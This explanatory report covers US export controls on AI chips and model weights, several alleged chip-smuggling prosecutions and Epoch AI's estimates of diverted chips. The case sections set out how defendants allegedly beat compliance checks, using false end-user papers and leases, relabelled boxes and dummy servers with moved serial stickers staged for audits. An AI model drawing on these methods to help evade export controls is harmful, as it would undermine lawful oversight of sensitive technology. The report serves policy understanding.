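# Diversion of AI Chips and Model Weights: How Unlicensed Actors Capture Their Value, and How Controls Are Checked

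## What does it mean to divert an AI chip or a model?

Diversion is the movement of a good from its authorised buyer, place or use to an unauthorised one. Customs officers deal with it in cigarettes, medicines and weapons. Since 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the most powerful processors to China, governments have also had to deal with the diversion of goods used for artificial intelligence (AI). The most important of these are AI chips and model weights.

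AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, B200 and B300, are processors for training and running large AI models. Buyers usually get them in servers that hold several chips each. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Training software feeds the model text or images, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. It repeats these steps until the developer stops the training and saves the numbers in a file. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of some chips, which then combine each new input with the stored numbers to compute an output. Anyone with the file and enough chips can therefore run the model without help from the firm that trained it.

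Economists would class AI chips and model weights as intermediate goods, which firms acquire to make something else, as a carmaker buys steel. An H100 has little use on its own and is valuable for what people build with it, such as a chatbot, a drug-screening service or a targeting system. Weights are one step further along the production chain, since a developer needs chips to produce them and an operator needs chips to run them. Tin and tantalum are also intermediate goods, and checks on their trade have a longer history than checks on chips or weights.

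### How chips and models normally reach their users

Some companies buy servers and install them in a data centre, but many rent instead. Renting is usually called remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, explains the term as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The customer sends in data and programs and gets results back, while the hardware stays where it is.

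Models also reach people in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish them for anyone to download. National Law Review's July 2026 article *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the leading US models as closed and the leading Chinese ones as downloadable. One of its examples is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the work.

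These arrangements leave the supplier with very different amounts of control. A cloud operator or a company that sells access to its model can cut off a customer in seconds. The seller of a server cannot do this once the machine has left the warehouse, and must rely on paperwork and the buyer's word. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that developers lose control of weights once they have published them.

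### Who gains from diversion, and what

Value capture is what an actor gains from a good. The gain can be money, through a resale margin, a fee or a tax, or the use of computing power or a model's abilities.

An invented case shows why it helps to distinguish the profit from diverting a chip from the benefit of using it. A trader buys a server for $300,000 in a country where the sale is lawful and resells it for $400,000 to a laboratory in a country where it is not. A freight company charges the trader $10,000 to repack the server and describe it as something else. The trader makes $90,000, and the freight company makes its fee less its costs. The laboratory makes no money and pays $100,000 over the ordinary price, but it gains a working server and, perhaps a year later, a model it could not otherwise have trained. A $200,000 fine would deter the trader because it exceeds the profit, but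 the laboratory might accept the same fine as a tolerable increase in the cost of computing.

Weights differ from chips because they can be copied. The police can in principle return a stolen server, but a thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing and no one can be sure of having recovered every copy. Actors can also gain some of the value of chips or weights without obtaining either. A company that rents chips abroad gets their computing power without importing any, and a developer who trains a model on another model's answers (distillation) gets some of its abilities without seeing the weights. Whether either practice is unlicensed depends on whose permission was required, which differs between chips and models.

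### Licences for chips

In the chip trade, the permission that matters is a government's, since the manufacturer is usually glad to sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules and decides on licence applications. Its rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so licence requirements continue to apply after a chip's first sale. The rules also cover many chips from foreign factories because they were made using US technology.

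Sending goods through another country does not remove the need for an export licence, as a case about chip-making equipment shows. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the US manufacturer Applied Materials shipped about $126 million worth of ion implanters in 2021 and 2022 to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a register of firms to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. The company had not applied for a licence, and in February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most that the statute allows.

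The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later, describes the original controls as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment and uses connected with supercomputers and chip-making. BIS later said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those critical for military advantage.

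The first version took account of the speed of the links between chips, so a manufacturer could get around it by slowing the links without reducing computing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the thresholds for the most tightly controlled class: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test catches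 small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise order in bulk to make up for their size.

In 2023, when Chinese buyers were using firms in other countries as transshipment points, BIS also expanded the licence requirement to cover 43 countries. Under a further requirement from that November, a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for a data centre in another country. Exporters later asked whether this further requirement still applied, because BIS had moved the text into a rule that it then declined to enforce. Guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), confirmed that it did.

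That rule was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS issued a replacement that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Which destinations need a licence

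The November rule went back to a list of countries. BIS puts countries in group D:1 for national-security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the countries in D:5. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences and five that the rule added because BIS saw a high risk of diversion there. The table follows A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

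| Destination or buyer | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China (including Hong Kong) and Macau | Licence needed. BIS reviews some chips up to the H200 class case by case and presumes refusal for the rest |
| Other countries in group D:5 | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, apart from those also in the partner groups A:5 and A:6 | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval |
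| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, except for transactions among pre-approved bodies; BIS presumes approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports monthly |
| A company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Licence needed wherever the company takes delivery |

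The Emirates have their own row because in July 2026 BIS moved the country to group A:5, for close partners, and allowed its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. Everyone else there still needs a licence. The November rule also includes a worldwide control on data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and stricter requirements for chip factories.

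Since autumn 2026, US government texts have often used "super intelligence", or SI, where other documents use "AI". BIS describes the November rule as one about "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", but the goods fall under the same classification numbers as before, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

### Which chips may lawfully go to China

The controls have mainly targeted China, and policy on chip exports there has changed several times. Nvidia designed the H20, a comparatively weak chip, for the Chinese market. On 9 April 2025 BIS told the company in a private letter that H20 exports to China would need a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. In July 2025 the government reversed the decision and sales resumed. National Law Review found no public document for the reversal, and the only one it found for the original restriction was Nvidia's own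 filing to investors.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, and a published rule sets out its status. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch conversion in which 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. That is roughly 16,000 per chip, which is more than three times the 2023 threshold but below the new ceiling.

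An applicant must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

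It is doubtful that the H20 could qualify by this route. Its performance is low enough, but the 50% cap is measured against American sales, and a chip made for China has few, if any. Its legality seems to rest on the unpublished decision of July 2025, and its exact current status is hard to establish from public documents.

A US licence does not guarantee that chips can enter China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the Chinese government, which wants its technology companies to use domestic processors, had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The article also reports a 25% tariff on H200s passing through the United States on their way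 to China, through which the US government captures value, as money, from a trade it has licensed.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, has never been approved. Exporters may still apply to sell H200s to China, although the main supplier has stopped selling them there for now.

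### Permission to hold weights

For a short time, it looked as if model weights would have their own licensing system. The AI Diffusion Rule created an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) for them, 4E091. According to JD Supra, it covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion a second, nearly four months. BIS would have presumed refusal for destinations outside a short list of allies. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad in data centres built around US chips.

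BIS wrote in its November 2026 rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". But the May 2025 announcement had been only a press release and an instruction to staff, and National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the control on weights was still in the regulations, where officials could have revived it without notice. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed that control, 4E091, along with the provision on foreign-trained models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms.

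Permission to hold a model's weights now depends mainly on their owner. A developer may let a cloud company store the weights or a partner run them, under a contract that sets what each may do, and employees handle them under their terms of employment. Against someone with no contract, the owner relies chiefly on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unlicensed holder of weights is therefore usually someone who lacks the owner's consent, whereas an unlicensed holder of chips may have bought them at full price from a willing seller. If a model is openly published, anyone who accepts the owner's terms has permission to hold its weights.

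The word "mainly" is necessary because the US government has kept some influence over models. It can attach conditions to chip licences. Under the January 2026 rule, cloud companies in China that receive H200-class chips must agree not to transfer weights trained on them. It can also send a company a private letter, as BIS did for the H20. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department informed the US developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

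On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reported on 30 June that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models, though in July National Law Review still described Mythos as open only to approved US institutions. The department did not need 4E091 or a published rule for any of this. Its letters also went further than 4E091 by restricting the use of models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to hand over.

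## How do restricted chips leave licensed channels?

The best-documented diversions begin with what looks like an ordinary sale. In four cases that prosecutors have made public since late 2025, a customer ordered and paid for chips or servers, and no one is accused of stealing them. Someone produced papers that listed a user in a place where the goods could lawfully go. The goods then went to China, or officials stopped them on the way there.

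Three of the four cases are American. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer, and two associates. Around the start of October prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near the city. Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, investigated a network that bought chips inside the United States. The fourth is from Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including a manager at Nvidia.

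Much of the evidence still consists of allegations. A US criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account, and an indictment is a set of charges that a grand jury has approved. Neither proves guilt. Two people and a company have pleaded guilty: Ting-Wei Sun in the Super Micro case, and Alan Hao Hsu and his firm Hao Global in the Gatekeeper case. Their pleas do not prove the charges against anyone else.

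### From order to delivery

A diversion needs a buyer that the seller can legally supply. In the Super Micro case, that buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In Gatekeeper, it was a company in Houston. Fox (2025), a BIS special agent, swears in *Criminal Complaint* that this company bought at least $60 million of Nvidia chips from one US supplier between October 2024 and May 2025, partly with money from companies in China.

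That supplier would have seen an American customer paying its bills. The customer's bank could more easily have spotted a problem, since at least $1.5 million came directly from a Hong Kong logistics company. The seller's best clue at this stage is probably order size. As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

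The seller also asks who will use the servers and where, and the customer answers with an end-user statement and supporting papers, such as a lease on data-centre space. Prosecutors say that the Super Micro defendants and executives at Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the user, and that one defendant helped to produce false leases to make it seem the company had room for everything it was buying. Lui's papers allegedly named users in Malaysia and Singapore. Since the customer supplies all these documents, a seller can check them only against outside evidence, such as confirmation from the landlord or the amount of electricity the building can draw.

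Checks at this stage stop some buyers. In a separate US case, three people allegedly tried to buy Nvidia chips and compatible Super Micro servers for shipment through Thailand. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the three made several attempts, failed its customer checks and received no chips from Nvidia. The company has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own sales.

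Next the goods travel to a country to which exports need no US licence, and this shipment can look entirely routine. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes an example from the Lui indictment. A purchase order to a US manufacturer covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. A packing list showed them leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. The United States did not then require a licence for Malaysia, so no official had to approve the sale. Exporters must still file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, but this notifies customs officers without requiring them to make a decision.

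In the Gatekeeper and Keelung cases, the seller may not have known that the chips would be exported. The Houston company arranged to collect chips from its supplier's distribution centre in the United States, and the papers in the Taiwanese case stated that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Judging by the documents, the seller needed no export licence.

The November 2026 rule narrowed the licence-free route by adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the BIS licensing list. All four appear in these cases as transit points or false destinations. Taiwan, Japan and Canada also appear, but BIS did not add them. A longer list of countries would not have affected the Houston company's purchases, because they were domestic.

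Repacking happens after delivery, when the seller can usually no longer see the goods. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm move Super Micro's servers into unmarked boxes. In Gatekeeper, workers at a New Jersey warehouse covered Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that agents could find no trace of, and the shipping papers described the contents as adapters. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), a second BIS agent, accuses Fanyue Gong, who owns a Brooklyn technology company, of hiring the workers.

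People in the warehouse could see much more than the manufacturer could. The orders sent to the logistics company that ran it did not list the pallets' contents, only their number, weight and size, but the company's representative had watched visiting "engineers" open boxes marked Nvidia. One of these workers told agents that he had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected "it was not a good thing", though Gong never explained the purpose of the job.

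Freight companies then carry the goods to China or Hong Kong. Soon after Lui's 27 servers left for Kuala Lumpur, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all of them had gone to China. In Gatekeeper, export declarations gave the final destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto airport. Computer equipment is unlikely to stay at such a facility, but this clue was in a US customs database, not in the manufacturer's files. By this point, the manufacturer can find out where its servers are only by asking to see them.

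### The Super Micro case

Super Micro builds servers around chips from Nvidia and other firms. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded it in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. Liaw left during an accounting scandal, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). He was also senior vice president for business development when prosecutors charged him. The other defendants are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

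Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, and from there to China in the unmarked boxes. Their chips included the H100, the H200 and the newer B200.

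Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of US-assembled servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, which would be about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years. They allege diversion on a scale of billions of dollars but give no total for what reached China over the whole period. Press reports often give the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, but that figure covers everything Company-1 bought.

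Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* identifies it as OBON, a firm in Thailand, and describes a route through Taiwan and Thailand. The article is weak evidence for a serious accusation. The Justice Department places the company only in Southeast Asia, and the indictment charges three individuals but no company.

Prosecutors say Super Micro's compliance department was one of the main obstacles to the scheme. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the department's holds on shipments lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1 to control what auditors could visit, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. In one instance, according to the indictment as reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), a compliance auditor who should have been inspecting the servers was being entertained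 elsewhere at Company-1's expense while Sun sent photographs and videos of the warehouse's contents.

Prosecutors say the warehouse held "dummy" servers, non-working copies that looked like the real ones. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of them at places where Company-1 claimed to keep its purchases, including for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, when the real servers had already left for China.

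Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker transferring labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the inspecting Commerce officer. Because stickers can be moved, an inspector has to open a server, and preferably switch it on, to confirm that the hardware is there. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the outcome.

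Super Micro is not a defendant. When the charges became public, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liang later told investors that the company was a victim. In August 2026, Super Micro announced that an investigation by independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The finding about sales is compatible with the charges, since the company's direct customer was Company-1. Super Micro also dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, but published few details.

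An earlier internal review at Super Micro gives some reason for caution about relying on such reviews. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned mid-audit, a board-led team examined 11 of the company's export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls, although the diversion was already under way if prosecutors have their dates right.

The cases against the three defendants have moved at different speeds:

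- **Sun** pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had contained only the first three. Sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.
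- **Liaw** denies the charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. He entered his plea on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) records. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence.
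- **Chang** has not appeared in court. The Justice Department described him as a fugitive in March, and no plea or verdict exists in his case.

### The charges in Taiwan

The Keelung case became public in May 2026, when a court ordered the detention of three men whom prosecutors suspected of forging documents to send Super Micro servers to Hong Kong and possibly mainland China. Prosecutors said the men "fully knew" the United States strictly regulated such sales (Taipei Times, 2026). In July, Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning.

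On 24 August prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, the group allegedly used false paperwork to show that all the servers would remain in Taiwan.

Prosecutors say that 74 of the servers reached China. According to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 50 went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went directly to China. An attempt to send the other 56 failed, and they are still in Taiwan. The direct shipments are unusual because most accounts of chip smuggling involve a detour through another country.

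Several of the accused had jobs that let them release or sell the goods. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, is not the Chang in the New York indictment. Prosecutors call the manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300s, and they want the maximum sentence of five years for the manager and three other defendants.

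The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) describes the indictment as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. If the account is right, Nvidia had an approval step between its chips and the customer, but the person responsible for it was part of the scheme.

Eight of the nine face charges of forging documents and breach of trust, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times (2026). The charges concern deception, although the export controls the group allegedly evaded are American. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two of its former employees.

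### Greg Lui and Operation Gatekeeper

Lui owns Earthmade Computer, in the City of Industry, east of Los Angeles. He is accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China, with chips including the H100 and the older A100. The 27 servers for Kuala Lumpur made up about 2.5% of that value. According to the Los Angeles Times, the alleged buyer was the Chinese government. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipment companies in Malaysia in 2024 alone.

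Federal agents arrested Lui two days after the indictment. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. There is no public record of a plea yet. The evidence prosecutors have described is largely bank records, emails and shipping papers. Companies that had no part in the alleged scheme would have held many of these documents.

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The unnamed Houston company in the two agents' complaints is probably Hao Global, because Hsu lives near Houston and the dates and products match.

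The complaints also describe how agents found the chips, which the public documents in the other cases mostly do not. On 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia products in the New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics company told them that 14 pallets were there and another 26 were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent entered the warehouse, saw two workers changing labels and asked them why. One said it was for "export purposes" and then declined to discuss it further. On 13 May, agents removed the goods, which were worth about $30 million.

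The people waiting for the shipment concluded that the undercover agent had stolen it. One of them offered $1 million for its return if inspectors could examine it first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them employees of that subsidiary. On 27 May they opened every box and checked the contents against an illustrated list. The money went into an account the US government had set up. Three lorries came for the chips the next morning, but BIS agents took the chips into custody.

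Prosecutors accuse Yuan of conspiring to violate the export controls and of later helping to devise a false story to tell BIS about who owned the shipment. They accuse Gong of conspiracy and smuggling. Both men faced only criminal complaints when the Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025, and the guilty pleas by Hsu and his company do not settle either case.

### Insiders, routes and discovery

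| Case | People inside the seller | Volume | Route | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Co-founder and a Taiwan manager | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly in China within weeks | United States, Taiwan, another Southeast Asian country, China | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027; one defendant absent |
| Keelung | Managers at Nvidia and Super Micro in Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Taiwan to China directly, or through Indonesia or Japan and Hong Kong | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
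| Lui | None in the reported charges | More than $300 million | United States, Malaysia or Singapore, China | One person indicted and arrested |
| Gatekeeper | None in the two complaints | At least $160 million exported or attempted | US warehouses, then Singapore, Malaysia or Canada, with Hong Kong and mainland China as destinations | Two guilty pleas; complaints against Yuan and Gong as of December 2025 |

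All four schemes depended on a false account of who would use the goods or where, but they differed most in who had to believe it. Lui and the Gatekeeper buyers were allegedly outsiders who had to convince their suppliers that they were genuine customers. In both cases involving insiders, the people allegedly deceived included the insiders' own colleagues. Better vetting should catch more outsiders, as Nvidia says it did with the three who tried to use Thailand. It is much less useful against a sales manager or board member who can vouch for the customer and argue with the compliance department.

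A scheme with an insider is not necessarily large. Super Micro's is by far the biggest of the four, but the 130 servers in Keelung would be worth about $37 million at Lui's price per server. Even if B300 servers cost several times as much as H100 servers, the total would probably be less than Lui's. A patient outsider with a willing supplier can apparently move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. Court cases cover only the schemes that somebody noticed, so estimates of the whole trade have to draw on other evidence.

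The routes have changed with the rules and with what each group could arrange. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence when Lui and the Gatekeeper network allegedly used those routes. The Keelung group is accused of using three routes for 74 servers, which suggests that it did not depend on any one country. Requiring a licence for exports to Indonesia might have complicated the largest of the three routes, but it would not have affected the 16 servers allegedly sent straight to China, which already required a licence.

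None of the published accounts credits an end-user statement or a routine audit with exposing a scheme. Information about a warehouse led agents to the Gatekeeper chips, and Super Micro says its cooperation led to arrests in Taiwan. In the Lui case, prosecutors have described the records they hold but have not explained what first led them to investigate. It is also unclear how the Super Micro investigation began. Compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 early enough to stop shipments, but the Justice Department has not disclosed whether those doubts reached the government or who was watching the cameras in the warehouse.

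## How many chips have been diverted, and who profits?

Nobody has a count of the diverted chips, so researchers have tried to estimate the total from court cases and press investigations. The most detailed study, *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

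An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, an A100 as roughly a third and an H20 as about 0.15. The estimate in physical chips is therefore lower, about 466,000. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's computing power, but only about 3% of the world's. It estimated the total smuggled computing power by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers find plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range contains nine in ten results. The researchers ran the simulation in two ways, one starting from chips that left lawful channels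 and the other from chips on sale in China.

### The route from diversion cases

The first route starts with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a student with six chips to Super Micro's $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power: Super Micro, with 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling, with 111,000.

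Epoch AI then discounts the list, because allegations can be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of Company-1's purchases reached China. The only amount prosecutors have specified is the $510 million, though they also say that most of the servers went to China. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate.

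Next comes the share of smuggling that anyone has detected. Suppose the midpoint is right for both large cases. Super Micro then contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other ten cases 30,000. Eighty per cent of that sum is roughly 150,000. Dividing by the detected share gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
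| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This calculation is much simpler than the simulation, but it comes close to the published result for the first route, a median of about 530,000 with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The same evidence can support a total eight times larger or smaller, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

Epoch AI also reports the detected share inconsistently. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference mainly affects the low estimate of the total, which in the rough calculation above is about 190,000 with an 80% share and 250,000 with a 60% share.

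The 25% figure is partly based on an analogy with tax evasion, where investigators catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. The analogy is sensible because chip smuggling resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling, in that one arrest can expose years of earlier invoices. But large schemes may be easier to find than small ones. If so, the known cases may already include most of the chips, and the true total would be nearer the bottom of the range.

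### The route from sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

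The second method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers would sell 1,600 chips each, or some 120,000 in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some buyers arrange their own imports, which raises the total to about 145,000. The simulation lets sales vary from seller to seller, so a few very large sellers can push the result higher.

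For the months in 2025 when the United States had blocked H20 sales, the model includes sellers that each sell up to 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times had reported that over $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in about three months, nearly $400 million of them through one dealer. The second method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

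Epoch AI averages the two estimates because they cover the same chips, and adding them would count those chips twice. It gives more weight to the estimate from diversion cases because indictments give specific quantities. That estimate has the lower median, but the combined result is 660,000, above the 615,000 midpoint of the two medians, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

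To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 400, 500 or 900, so each has a median of 500. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results, with a median of 650. The median rises because five of the nine pairs include at least one 900, and each of those pairs averages 650 or more.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because a low draw from one often offsets a high draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Both estimates use press investigations, and five cases appear in both, so the published range may be somewhat too narrow.

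### Earlier estimates

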